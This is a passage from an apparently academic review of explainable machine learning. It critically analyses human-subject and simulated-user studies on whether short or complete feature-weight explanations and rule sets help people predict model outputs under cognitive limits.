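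The same problem affects certificates. In the example with 101 questions, the first question had an error of less than one in a billion because the other answers were independent. If one applicant in a hundred answered no to nearly all the minor questions, the error would be about 1%. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) therefore defines its probabilistic explanations for any distribution of inputs, not just the uniform one. The listed features keep their values, and the others are drawn from that distribution. The stated probability is then correct for the chosen population, but someone still has to choose one that matches the cases the reader will see.

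Explanation methods involve a similar choice about how to simulate removing a feature. Some replace it with a neutral value, and others average over many possible values. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the feature's conditional distribution, meaning the values it tends to have given the features that remain, is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That is a good reason to use it to describe the model's average behavior. But it also builds the usual correlations between features into the explanation, which can still mislead a reader who has to predict an unusual case.

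### The wiggle functions

Nofshin and colleagues measured what a two-feature explanation loses on functions they designed to depend on many inputs. In one of these, the wiggle function, the value of the first input determines which of four weighted sums applies. They say the function has ten inputs, but the weights they print have eleven columns.

They compared the function's yes/no decisions with those reconstructed from each explanation. For the inputs being explained, the losses were as follows:

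| Explanation | Share of decisions it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Faithful, nearly all features | 0.05 |
| Two features, chosen for each input | 0.45 |
| Same weights for every input | 0.43 |
| Same two features for every input | 0.41 |

The two-feature explanation had a loss of 0.45, barely better than a coin toss, and choosing its features separately for each input gave no advantage over using the same two every time. The faithful explanation used the function's own weights, so its loss should have been zero, but it was 0.05, and the paper doesn't explain why.

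The loss of 0.45 probably overstates how badly a two-feature explanation must perform. Nofshin and colleagues optimised the explanations on inputs near the boundary between the two decisions, where the total is close to zero, so leaving out even a small term can reverse the decision. If the inputs were instead independent and normally distributed around zero, the agreement formula would give 74% to 82% agreement for the two largest weights in each of the four sums, a loss of roughly 0.2.

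The weights may also have been worse than necessary. For this function, Nofshin and colleagues kept the two largest weights from the faithful explanation and deleted the rest, instead of searching for the most faithful two-feature explanation. A refitted explanation might have lost less. The experiment shows that cutting a list to two features can destroy most of its value, but not that every two-feature explanation of this function would do so badly.

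For inputs a short distance away (0.01), the reported loss rises to 0.50 for the faithful explanation and 0.88 for the two-feature one. These figures are hard to interpret. If an explanation got 88% of yes/no decisions wrong, reversing its answers would make 88% of them right, so the loss may not be a simple share of wrong decisions. If the increase is real, it would matter a great deal to the clerk, who has to apply one applicant's explanation to another.

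A second function adds a wave to a straight-line trend for each feature:

$$f(x) = \sum_{d} \left(5\sin(20x_d) + w_d x_d\right)$$

The trend weights are between −20 and 20, but each wave's slope goes up to 100, so the waves matter more than the trends near any given input. Because the waves are all the same size, no two features dominate everywhere. The output is a number instead of a decision, so the loss is squared error. This loss was 3.26 for the faithful explanation and 23.90 for the two-feature one, about seven times as large. Nofshin and colleagues again deleted weights without refitting the rest.

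### What a human experiment would need

All these losses were calculated without human readers. None of the human experiments described so far tests whether a short or a complete explanation better helps people predict the output of a function like this. Slack and colleagues always showed the whole model. Nofshin and colleagues used the wiggle function with people, but only to ask whether a decision had relied on a forbidden feature. For forward simulation, they gave people a function that relies on only one feature at a time, so a short explanation could be faithful.

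We therefore can't tell from their forward simulation results whether short explanations help when many features matter. Someone could test this by giving people models A and B, with both a short and a complete list of weights for each. Each kind of list would be the same length for both models, so the amount of reading would be unlikely to explain a difference in results between the models.

Such an experiment would need about 80 independent predictions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the complete list's 19-point advantage on model B at the usual 5% significance level. That advantage was calculated earlier for an error-prone reader. Detecting the short list's two-point advantage on model A would take roughly 3,000 predictions per group.

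## Limited and unlimited users compared, in simulation and with people

Nofshin and colleagues tested whether a reader's limits change which explanation works best. They gave the same explanations to two simulated users, one who could add up every term and one who could add up only two. They then gave people some of the same tasks, with time pressure as the limit. A short explanation helped the limited simulated user on one function, where decisions depend on a single feature at a time. The human results give this some support, but much of that support comes from the better-performing half of the participants.

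### Building the simulation

User studies are slow and costly, and there are too many combinations of function, task and explanation to test them all on people. Nofshin and colleagues therefore use proxy users, computer models that stand in for people, to find combinations where the choice of explanation makes a difference, and they run human studies only on those. The approach comes from robotics, where engineers test in simulation before risking expensive hardware. They say that most of the combinations they tried at first produced no preference for any property, and they describe their final examples as highly engineered. The study can therefore show that limits sometimes matter, but not how often they do.

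They used three functions. The first, the box function, takes three numbers between 0 and 1, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. If $x_3$ is at most 0.25, or between 0.5 and 0.75, the output depends only on whether $x_2$ is above 0.5. Otherwise it depends only on whether $x_1$ is above 0.5. The other two, both from the previous section, are the wiggle function and the function that adds waves to straight-line trends, called the trend function from here on.

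They made four explanations for each function, using their knowledge of how it works. This wouldn't be possible with a model whose workings are unknown.

| Explanation | Box function | Wiggle function | Trend function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The function's own weights plus some extra ones | The function's own weights | A line fitted to nearby points |
| Sparse | The function's own weights | The two largest faithful weights | The two largest faithful weights |
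| Robust | The best of many random lists, the same for every input | The same method | The weights of the trend |
| Sparse and robust | The best of many random two-weight lists, the same for every input | The same method | The same method |

Each proxy user is a decision tree, a model that reaches an answer through a series of yes/no questions, limited here to two. It learns the task from ten examples with the correct answers, roughly as many as a person would work through in one sitting. The data it receives includes the input, the explanation and the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by its weight, with numbers rounded to one significant figure.

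The two users differ only in that sum. The unlimited user gets the sum of all the terms, and the limited user gets the sum of the two with the largest weights. Neither has to do arithmetic or makes mistakes, so the limit is the hard cap described earlier, with a fixed rule for choosing the features.

The unlimited user is also much more limited than the ideal agent in Blackwell's theorem, since it has only ten examples and two questions. When Nofshin and colleagues replaced the trees with small neural networks, the ranking of the explanations stayed mostly the same.

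### Forward simulation by the two users

Three functions, three tasks and two users make 18 conditions. The first version of the paper, which Nofshin and colleagues posted in May 2024, covers eight of them. The September version added the trend function and the counterfactual task. These are the first version's accuracies for forward simulation, averaged over ten runs:

| Function | User | Faithful | Sparse | Robust | Sparse and robust |
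|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Limited | 69% | 88% | 67% | 67% |
| Box | Unlimited | 92% | 88% | 67% | 67% |
| Wiggle | Limited | 51% | 51% | 54% | 54% |
| Wiggle | Unlimited | 99% | 51% | 54% | 54% |

On the box function, the limited user does 19 points better with the sparse explanation than with the faithful one. The unlimited user does about equally well with either, given margins of error of about 10 points. The design guarantees that both users score the same with the sparse explanation, because it has only two weights and both users get the same sum from them.

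The wiggle function shows that a limited user doesn't always benefit from a short explanation. The limited user is close to guessing with each of the four explanations. The two-weight list omits too much to be useful, and the full list is useful only to someone who can add it all up. A better two-weight explanation might have helped somewhat, for the reasons given in the previous section.

No condition leaves out the explanation, so it's hard to tell how much the explanations helped. If the inputs are spread evenly, someone who ignores the explanation and always checks whether $x_1$ is above 0.5 gets 75% of the box function's outputs right. A tree with two questions can reach 87.5% without an explanation if the first question is whether $x_3$ is above 0.25, although ten examples will rarely be enough to learn this tree. The limited user's 69% with the faithful explanation may therefore be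 no better than its score would be without one.

### The extra weights

The result for the box function depends on how Nofshin and colleagues made the longer explanation. In the region where only $x_2$ affects the output, the function's own weights on $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and a constant are (0, −1, 0, 0.5). The weighted sum, $0.5 - x_2$, changes sign exactly where the decision changes. This explanation is complete for inputs in that region even though it has only two non-zero weights.

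A faithful explanation of this function would therefore have been identical to the sparse one. To get a longer list for comparison, Nofshin and colleagues replaced zeros with extra weights, typically 0.6. One of their examples has the weights (0, −1, 0.6, 0.5). Here is what a user would calculate for an input with $x_2 = 0.3$ and $x_3 = 0.2$:

| What the user adds up | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
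| All the weights on the padded list | −0.30 + 0.12 + 0.50 | +0.32 |
| The two largest weights on the padded list | −0.30 + 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Both weights on the sparse list | −0.30 + 0.50 | +0.20 |

The correct total is positive, so only the limited user with the padded list gets the wrong sign. (A positive total means that $x_2$ is below 0.5, the reverse of the function as printed. This doesn't matter to a user who learns from examples which sign goes with which answer.)

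The limited user goes wrong because the false weight of 0.6 takes the place of the constant, 0.5. If the false weight had been 0.4, the two largest weights would have been −1 and 0.5, and the limited user would have got the same total as with the sparse list. A reader who picked the two largest products instead of the two largest weights would also have got +0.20. The disadvantage therefore depends on both the rule for choosing terms and the size of the false weight. A tree can partly compensate by learning a cut-off other than zero, so this example doesn't give the limited user's exact error rate.

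Nofshin and colleagues had good reason to pad the list, because they wanted to vary the explanation's length while keeping its faithfulness about the same. In the September version the losses are close, at 0.07 for the padded list and 0.04 for the sparse one. In some examples the extra weights cancel out. For the input (0.7, 0.5, 0.8), the weights of −0.96 on $x_2$ and 0.6 on $x_3$ add −0.48 and +0.48 to the total.

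But this means the simulation compares a short, complete explanation with the same explanation plus false entries. The clerk's choice is different, because the eight smaller weights on the bank's long list are real influences on the decision. The box function is good evidence that large irrelevant weights can mislead a reader who looks only at the largest ones, but not that leaving out features that matter helps anyone.

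### Looking for a forbidden feature

In the forbidden-feature task on the box function, both users scored 100% with every explanation, because the function always used the forbidden feature, so the answer was always yes. On the wiggle function, both scored 94% with the faithful explanation, 53% with the sparse one and 56% with each of the other two.

The users score the same because the task only requires them to check whether one weight is zero, not to compute a sum. In the human version, the forbidden feature is an alien's "glow", and its weights in the wiggle function's four sums are 0, 0.2, 0 and −0.8. None of these is among the two largest in its sum, so the sparse explanation always gives glow a weight of zero, whether or not the function used it. The robust explanations don't change from one input to the next, so they can't show whether glow was used either.

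That makes the result nearly inevitable, but it still illustrates a problem with short lists. In the fourth sum, glow has a weight of −0.8, and the largest weights are 1 and −1. Glow is clearly important there, but someone who relied on a two-weight list would not learn that.

The study's test for whether a feature was used is looser than the formal definition suggests. In the practice cases, the correct answer was "yes" when glow had a non-zero weight and "no" when its weight was zero. A weight of 0.2 often won't change the decision, so an auditor couldn't rely on this test alone to find out whether glow had made a difference.

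The wiggle function has ten inputs but eleven columns of weights, which the study screen for this task also seems to explain. The eleventh weight multiplies a constant, which participants saw as a "neural sync" score of 100 out of 100.

### Predicting the effect of a change

In the counterfactual task on the trend function, whether the output rises or falls can depend on how large the change is. For a feature with a trend weight of 20, the slope at the current input is

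$$100\cos(20x) + 20$$

This slope is negative 44% of the time, even though increasing the feature raises the output in the long run. A locally faithful explanation gives roughly this slope, so it is often wrong about the direction in which a large change would move the output.

One study screen shows an alien whose core temperature, which has a trend weight of 20, falls by 15. The trend lowers the output by 300, and the wave can change it by at most 10, so the output must fall. The robust explanation lists the trend weights. It gives the right direction for any change in core temperature larger than 0.5, and for any change larger than 10 in a feature with a trend weight of 1.

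Even an unlimited user should therefore do better with the robust explanation when changes are as large as 15, because it describes the function better over long distances, not because stability itself helps. For a very small change, the local slope would be the better guide.

### Diagnosing aliens

For the human study, Nofshin and colleagues turned these tasks into a story about alien medicine. In forward simulation, participants saw an alien's measurements, such as its glow and antenna length, and decided whether the function would classify it as healthy or sick. The explanation appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". Participants couldn't rely on what they already knew because the setting was invented, and the story didn't mention AI, so that differences in how much people trust it wouldn't affect their answers.

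Participants first answered questions to check that they understood the task. They then studied ten practice cases with the correct answers, for as long as they liked, and judged 30 test cases without being told the answers. Each person saw only one type of explanation. The forward simulation task used the box function, and the forbidden-feature task used the wiggle function. The screen for the counterfactual task matches the trend function.

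To reduce participants' cognitive budget, the researchers displayed a countdown for the whole test and a suggested time for each alien. One screen showed a suggested time of 13 seconds. At two seconds per operation, using four weights would take 16 seconds and using two would take 8, so only the two-weight list would fit. But participants could spend longer on an alien if they wanted to.

The same screen shows that people could fall into the limited user's trap:

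| Measurement | Value | Weight shown | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core temperature | 0.9 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Glow | 0.4 | −1 | −0.40 |
| Antenna length | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Hearing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The four terms add up to +0.10, which has the right sign, but the two with the largest weights add up to −0.28. Only glow affects this alien's diagnosis, and hearing serves as the constant. The extra weights on core temperature and antenna length cancel out, but participants had no way of knowing that.

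The researchers recruited 287 people and analysed data from 156, with a median of 10 for each combination of task and explanation. The differences predicted from the proxy users held in 7 of 17 comparisons among all participants, and in 13 of 17 among the top half. Results from an earlier round, with eight people per group, also favoured the sparse explanation under time pressure and the faithful one for forbidden features, though some confidence intervals overlapped.

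Seven of the 17 predictions reached significance, which is clearly better than chance, since 17 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. The other ten don't show that people and proxies behave differently, because with ten people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

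### What participants said they did

After the practice cases, participants described how they planned to make their decisions. Nofshin and colleagues sorted the answers into categories:

| Use of the explanation | Participants, out of 156 |
|---|---|
| A reasonable strategy for the task | 36 |
| Misused the explanation | 8 |
| Ignored the explanation | 44 |
| Had no strategy | 16 |

These categories cover at most 104 people. Only 15 participants described multiplying the weights by the measurements and adding them up. Both proxy users are given the result of this calculation. Even if only half of the participants did forward simulation, those 15 would be about one in five of them. Many others looked for patterns in the measurements, such as a normal range for glow.

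Another four people in forward simulation used a shortcut. They looked for a measurement with a negative weight and called the alien sick if its value was 50 or more. This works perfectly with the sparse explanation, which has one negative weight. The padded list often has two, and then people can't tell which measurement to check. This is another way the sparse explanation could help people even if they never reach a limit on how many terms they can add.

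The exit survey also raises doubts about whether people noticed the difference in length. Participants rated faithful explanations highly for narrowing down the number of measurements they had to look at, although that question was meant to identify sparse explanations. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that people may have thought it was about how useful the explanation was.

### Sparse against faithful under time pressure

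The paper appears to contradict itself on the most important comparison for the clerk, between the sparse and faithful explanations under time pressure. The text reports that the sparse explanation did better ($p < 0.01$), but the results table shows no significant difference among all the participants.

The two statements almost certainly describe different groups. Of the 13 predicted differences that held among the top half of participants, ten belong to the other tasks, which leaves three for forward simulation under time pressure. That count fits the $p$-value in the text. So the sparse explanation did significantly better among that half but not among all 156 participants.

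Looking at the top-scoring half makes sense because the proxy users always have the weighted sum, so they can't represent someone who ignores the explanation. But choosing people by their test scores means selecting on the same thing the researchers want to compare, which causes two problems.

Comparing only the top half of each group can overstate the average effect of the explanation. Suppose that people who discover the right rule score 90% and everyone else scores 50%. If five out of ten people discover it with the sparse list and three out of ten with the padded list, the averages are 70% and 62%, a gap of 8 points. Among the top five in each group, the averages are 90% and 74%, a gap of 16 points.

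Second, ordinary significance tests become too lenient. Picking the top half makes each group look more uniform than it was, and the usual formulas don't allow for the cut-off varying between samples. If scores are normally distributed and the groups are large, a standard test at the 5% level on the top halves gives a false alarm about 15% of the time. Over 17 tests, that would be two to three false alarms on average, so chance can't account for all 13 differences, but a single $p$-value from the top half deserves less weight than usual.

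The top half of 156 people is also only 27% of the 287 who signed up. Selecting people by the strategy they described before the test would be better but still not ideal, because a clearer explanation may lead more people to find a good strategy. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* took the simpler approach of specifying in advance that its main measure would be each participant's accuracy across all 20 test trials.

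To show that time pressure caused the sparse explanation's lead, a study has to find a larger lead with time pressure than without it, not just a clear lead under pressure. In the simulation, the lead went from −4 points for the unlimited user to +19 for the limited one. In the human study, the uncertainty about such a change is about 1.4 times the uncertainty about either lead alone, if the groups are equally large and variable. The lead could easily be significant in one condition and not in the other even if the true leads were the same.

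### How the researchers chose the test cases

The researchers chose the 30 test cases from a pool of 500 based on how the proxy user had answered them. In ten cases the proxy had done equally well with the different explanations, in ten it had been right with the explanation that worked best overall, and in ten it had been wrong with that explanation.

This is fairer than picking only the cases that favoured the hypothesis, but it makes the test unrepresentative. According to the first version's figures, the limited user gets about 12% of the box function's cases wrong with the sparse explanation. Such cases make up a third of the human test, so a person who behaved exactly like the proxy would score at most 67%, although the proxy scores 88% on the full range of cases.

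The first version describes the second and third groups slightly differently, as cases in which the proxy did better, or worse, with the best explanation than with another one. On such a test, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out for anyone who behaved like the proxy. If people still did much better with the best explanation, that would support the explanation but count against the proxy as a model of people. Under either description, we can't tell from the human scores how much a sparse explanation would help with a typical case.

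### Later studies with related users

Brian Lim, a co-author, has since worked on two larger studies with real datasets. Both are relevant to the assumptions behind the two proxy users, though neither is a replication.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked people to predict a model's decisions on wine quality, forest types or income, with five features per case. The researchers first had 20 students think aloud. All who saw signed attributions ended up adding the influences for and against each answer. They often looked only at the largest bars, and considered the smaller ones when the total seemed close to zero.

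These students' behaviour falls between that of the two proxy users, because they used few features when a few were enough and more when the decision was close. A long list adds little work for such a reader in easy cases and helps in hard ones. But the task was easier than diagnosing aliens, because the bars already showed each feature's contribution and the students didn't have to multiply anything.

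Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online and compared them with several kinds of proxy user. Decision trees trained on ten examples did worse than people given signed attributions. Unlike the trees in the alien study, these trees were not given the sum of the contributions and had to learn to add them up. Simple trees therefore seem plausible stand-ins for people only if the researchers supply that sum.

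The researchers also built their own model from the strategies the students described. It predicted people's individual answers better than the other proxies did. With signed attributions, however, a small neural network scored better on a measure that penalises extra parameters (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

In simulations with one to nine features, the model's accuracy rose with the number of features as long as it had signed attributions. The simulations can't show whether long lists overload people, because the model adds up all the attributions without making mistakes.

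The other study comes closer to testing length by itself. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people explanations of models that predicted wine quality or whether mushrooms were edible. One format was a list of weights, three or six of them non-zero, that stayed the same for every case. Another was a small or slightly larger decision tree, and some participants saw a mixture of the two. The participants predicted the model's decisions in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory.

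The researchers picked cases so that every explanation agreed with the model 90% of the time, which removed a short list's usual disadvantage of being less faithful. The longer list also didn't need any false weights. If people struggle to use six weights, they should have done better with three.

Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination with the other conditions, so the researchers dropped it from their analysis. They don't report the size of the effect, and they guaranteed only 20 participants per condition, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. Six weights may also be too few to cause people much trouble. The comprehension check excluded 300 other people, probably including many of those who would have struggled most.

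Interviews with 24 students suggest how people cope with a list of six weights. Several students in effect shortened the list themselves. Some multiplied each weight by its feature's value and added the results, but they rounded heavily and dismissed small contributions. Others didn't multiply, and judged by the sign of each weight and whether the feature's value looked high or low.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues modeled a user who weighs the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes. The model assumes that reading an item takes one second and each calculation takes two. With more weight on time, the simulated user considered fewer features and was less accurate. Time pressure can therefore make people use fewer features even when the explanation lists them all.

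## Experiments that vary how much of a model people see

The comparison of three weights with six may have had too few participants to detect a moderate benefit from the shorter list. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four much larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in total and hypotheses registered before each one. These compared two weights with eight, and participants were clearly better at forward simulation with the shorter list.

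### Apartment prices with two or eight features

Participants recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups also had help from a model, a weighted sum of either all eight facts or only two (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), with its weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

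In the first two experiments, participants practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and then the actual price for each. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The second had 750 and divided the prices by ten, in case New York's high prices had confused people.

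The group with two visible weights guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other three groups with a model, both in the first experiment (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001) and in the second (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). The group with eight visible weights did worst. Here is how it compared with the other three, where a positive t means a larger error or a larger gap:

| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
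|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | t = 7.96, p < 0.001 | t = 7.23, p < 0.001 |
| Gap between own estimate and the model's prediction | t = 2.37, p = 0.018 | t = 2.49, p = 0.012 |
| Error in estimating the actual price | t = 2.68, p = 0.007 | t = 4.78, p < 0.001 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons. They singled out the worst of four groups after seeing the results, so the p-value of 0.018 is less convincing than it looks. But the same group did worst on all three measures in both experiments, and the effect on forward simulation is far too large to be explained by picking the worst group afterward.

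The test statistics also allow a comparison with people who saw no weights. If guesses varied about equally within each group, showing two weights reduced the average error in forward simulation by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with hiding them, while showing all eight increased it by 0.3 to 0.4. Perhaps people without weights guessed from similar practice apartments, while people with eight weights attempted the sum and got it wrong. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

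### Why the short list cost no accuracy

The researchers chose ten of the 12 test apartments so that both models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000. They did this so that only the presentation of the model would differ between groups. But it also means that, for these apartments, using two features instead of eight did not make the rounded predictions less accurate.

They also gave both models the same weights for bathrooms and floor area and the same constant, so the long list contained the whole of the short one. This is the calculation for one of the test apartments, using the weights implied by the published features and predictions:

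| Item | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2 | $350,000 | $700,000 |
| Floor area (square feet) | 1,530 | $1,000 | $1,530,000 |
| Constant | | | −$260,000 |
| **Two-feature prediction** | | | **$1,970,000** |
| Bedrooms | 3 | $90,000 | $270,000 |
| Total rooms | 5 | −$25,000 | −$125,000 |
| Days on the market | 15 | −$200 | −$3,000 |
| Maintenance fee | 1,550 | −$110 | −$170,500 |
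| Miles to the subway | 0.226 | $100,000 | $22,600 |
| Miles to a school | 0.251 | $100,000 | $25,100 |
| **Eight-feature prediction** | | | **$1,989,200** |

Both predictions round to $2.0 million. A participant who saw eight weights could have skipped the last six features and still been right, but only because those six contributions nearly cancel, which the participant could not have seen from the list. The bedrooms alone add $270,000, so someone who included them and then stopped would have guessed $2.2 million.

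This partly answers the objection that readers can ignore what they don't need in a long list. Only someone who has already done the calculation, such as the designer of the explanation, can see that several large contributions cancel out.

The experiments are strong evidence that people make bigger mistakes predicting a model when they see eight weights than when they see two, even without a deadline for each apartment. They don't show that a shorter explanation helps people overall when the features it leaves out change the output, because the researchers excluded such apartments. Each group also predicted the model it was shown, so nobody used a short explanation to predict a model with more weights.

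### Following the model and noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely people followed a model with two visible weights and one with eight hidden weights, either in the first experiment (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5) or in the second (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626). They had expected people to follow the simple, visible model more closely.

The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction from an estimate they had made before seeing it. Adopting the prediction scores 1, and going halfway scores 0.5. Again there was no significant difference (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it any better. In the first two experiments, their own estimates for ordinary apartments were less accurate than the model's, so most would have done better by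 copying it.

The last two test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicts a price of $1,516,000. A person who noticed the odd layout should have guessed well below that. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the model's price than those who could not, in both the first experiment (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003) and the second (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

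In the third experiment, this difference disappeared (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847). The researchers suggested two reasons. Participants had made their own estimates before they saw the model, so they may have noticed the odd layout before any weights could distract them. They also had their own first estimate in front of them when they made the final one. Participants in the earlier experiments instead had their guess of the model's prediction in front of them, and may have moved their final estimate towards that guess.

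The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step. It used two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and half the participants saw a red warning about the odd layout.

| | First odd apartment | Second odd apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of visible weights, no warning | t = −3.65, p < 0.001 | t = −3.51, p < 0.001 |
| Effect of visible weights, with warning | t = −0.004, p = 0.996 | t = −1.64, p = 0.101 |

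Negative values mean that people with visible weights corrected the model less. The warning largely removed this harm, although the evidence is stronger for the first apartment. Assuming the groups were equally variable, the reduction in the effect is about 2.6 times its standard error for the first apartment and 1.3 times for the second.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues see this as a sign of information overload. If so, very little information can cause it. Everyone in the fourth experiment had the two-feature model, so the harm came from seeing just two weights and a constant instead of none, and the list could hardly have been made shorter. The warning also told people to take the unusual layout into account when they made their predictions, which could help even someone who wasn't overloaded.

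Seeing the weights affected how well people noticed mistakes much more than the number of features did. Of the four presentations, the short list with visible weights was the best for predicting the model but one of the two worst for correcting it.

### Longer sets of rules

An explanation can also be a decision set, which is a list of independent if–then rules that the reader searches for the one that fits the case. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people for experiments with such rules. The rules described what an alien liked to eat in various situations or which drugs treated its symptoms. Participants saw the alien's situation, the rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

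*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of material with 900 recruits and added two tasks, forward simulation and a yes/no version of counterfactual simulation.

Both teams varied four things: the number of lines, the number of terms in each rule's recommendation, how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules, and the number of new concepts. A new concept might be "windy", defined as "coughing or checking the news". The rules either used the name, with the definition on a line of its own, or wrote out the definition wherever it was needed. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for the food and medical stories:

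| Change | Narayanan and colleagues (food / medical) | Lage and colleagues (food / medical) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Definitions written out instead of named | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |

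People took about 30 seconds longer with ten lines than with two in the first study, and eight or nine seconds longer in the second. Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance. After correcting for the number of tests, Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of repetition. They report that extra lines had a significant effect only in the food stories, but the p-values in the longer write-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, suggest that it was in the medical stories instead.

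Naming a concept made people slower, which surprised both teams. This may still be consistent with the benefit of chunking, because these participants had to look up each definition and apply it, while a loan officer already knows what "credit history" covers. A new name may start to save effort only after a reader has used it many times.

### Accuracy without a deadline

Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any kind of complexity on accuracy. This result is fairly informative for the number of lines. If people were right 85% of the time with two lines, the 95% intervals allow a drop with ten lines of at most about two percentage points in the medical stories and six in the food stories.

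In the earlier study, the estimates show accuracy falling as lines were added (p = 0.004 for food and p = 0.0001 for medicine), although Narayanan and colleagues conclude that complexity had little effect on accuracy. Only the medicine result is significant after their correction for multiple tests. The size of the drop depends on which type of regression produced the coefficients. Narayanan and colleagues say it was logistic, which would mean that eight extra lines lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points. But with 73 people answering 12 questions each, such a small drop couldn't be significant at that level. The p-values fit an ordinary linear regression much better, and the drop would then be about 9 points for food and 14 for medicine.

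The two studies may differ on accuracy, but both found that people took longer. Participants in both were told to put accuracy first and speed second, and neither study reports a time limit. People could make up for a longer explanation by spending more time on it, which would hide the effect of cognitive limits.

Suppose someone needs 20 seconds to check two lines and 3.5 seconds for each extra line, so ten lines take 48 seconds. If they are right 90% of the time whenever they finish, an untimed experiment finds no difference in accuracy between two lines and ten. With a 30-second limit, they can finish two lines but not ten. If they guess at random between two answers when time runs out, their accuracy is 90% with two lines and 50% with ten.

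In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues similarly found that participants who were told to answer quickly or put under time pressure preferred to guess rather than risk not answering. The researchers therefore avoided time pressure, although the guessing may itself have been a budget effect. The study of alien diagnoses, by contrast, used a countdown to create such an effect.

The researchers also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of 600 people in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second. This probably removed the people who struggled most with rules. Both teams measured response times only for correct answers, so the figures don't include people who gave up on a long explanation and guessed wrong.

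Each added line also takes more work to use in a weighted sum than in a set of rules. Most rules in a decision set don't apply to a given case, so a reader can discard them after a glance, whereas every line of a weighted sum adds to the total. Someone can search ten rules as accurately as two and still be unable to add ten products. This may be why length harmed people's predictions of apartment prices more than their use of rules.

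### The cognitive window

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tried to define when machine-learned rules help or harm a learner. They call the useful range a cognitive window and set two conditions for it.

The first concerns learning the rules. Ai and colleagues picture a learner as searching through all the sets of rules that could be built from familiar parts. If the learner has $m$ templates for rules and $p$ basic concepts, and each rule has at most $j$ conditions, the number of possible sets of $n$ rules is at most

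$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

With the experiment's values ($m = 4$, $p = 2$, $j = 2$), this equals $32^n$. Two rules give about a thousand possibilities, four about a million, and seven about 34 billion. Each group of people has a limit, and an explanation that exceeds it should make them perform worse than if they had learned alone.

The second condition is that following the rules must take less work than solving the problem from basic knowledge. Otherwise, the explanation shouldn't help. Ai and colleagues measure this work by counting the symbols a person has to handle at each step. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square, and working out a single legal move takes 34 in their example. This condition is a more precise version of the assumption Guo and colleagues identified, that an explanation must take less mental work than the features it summarises.

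To test these ideas, the researchers had a program learn rules for winning noughts and crosses. They disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources so participants wouldn't recognise it. Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in 15 new positions. During training, everyone was given the right answers, but only half also saw explanations based on the program's rules.

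The main comparison had 29 people in each group, selected from 90 because their initial scores were close to average.

| Position | Program's rule | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the winning move | None found |
| Win in two moves | Get two open pairs and leave the opponent none | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Seven linked rules about pairs over several moves | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

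An open pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The second rule is short, and it saves work because the player can count open pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies. The first rule saves no work, because a player can see an immediate win without it. The third saves work but is too long to learn.

The results fit the window well, but they aren't an independent test of it, because Ai and colleagues based their estimate of how many rules people could learn on the strategies that participants in the same experiments wrote down. Online participants seldom described more than two rules and students seldom more than four, so a seven-rule strategy exceeded both limits. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The researchers attribute this to adults already knowing the game and to younger students being overwhelmed.

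The long rule was also available only for the hardest positions. A shorter version might have helped people win in three moves, but nobody tested one. Participants had to use the explanation from memory, unlike the bank's clerk. The harm is still worth taking seriously, because the explanations were correct and the comparison included people who were given no explanation.

### Fewer features or simpler curves

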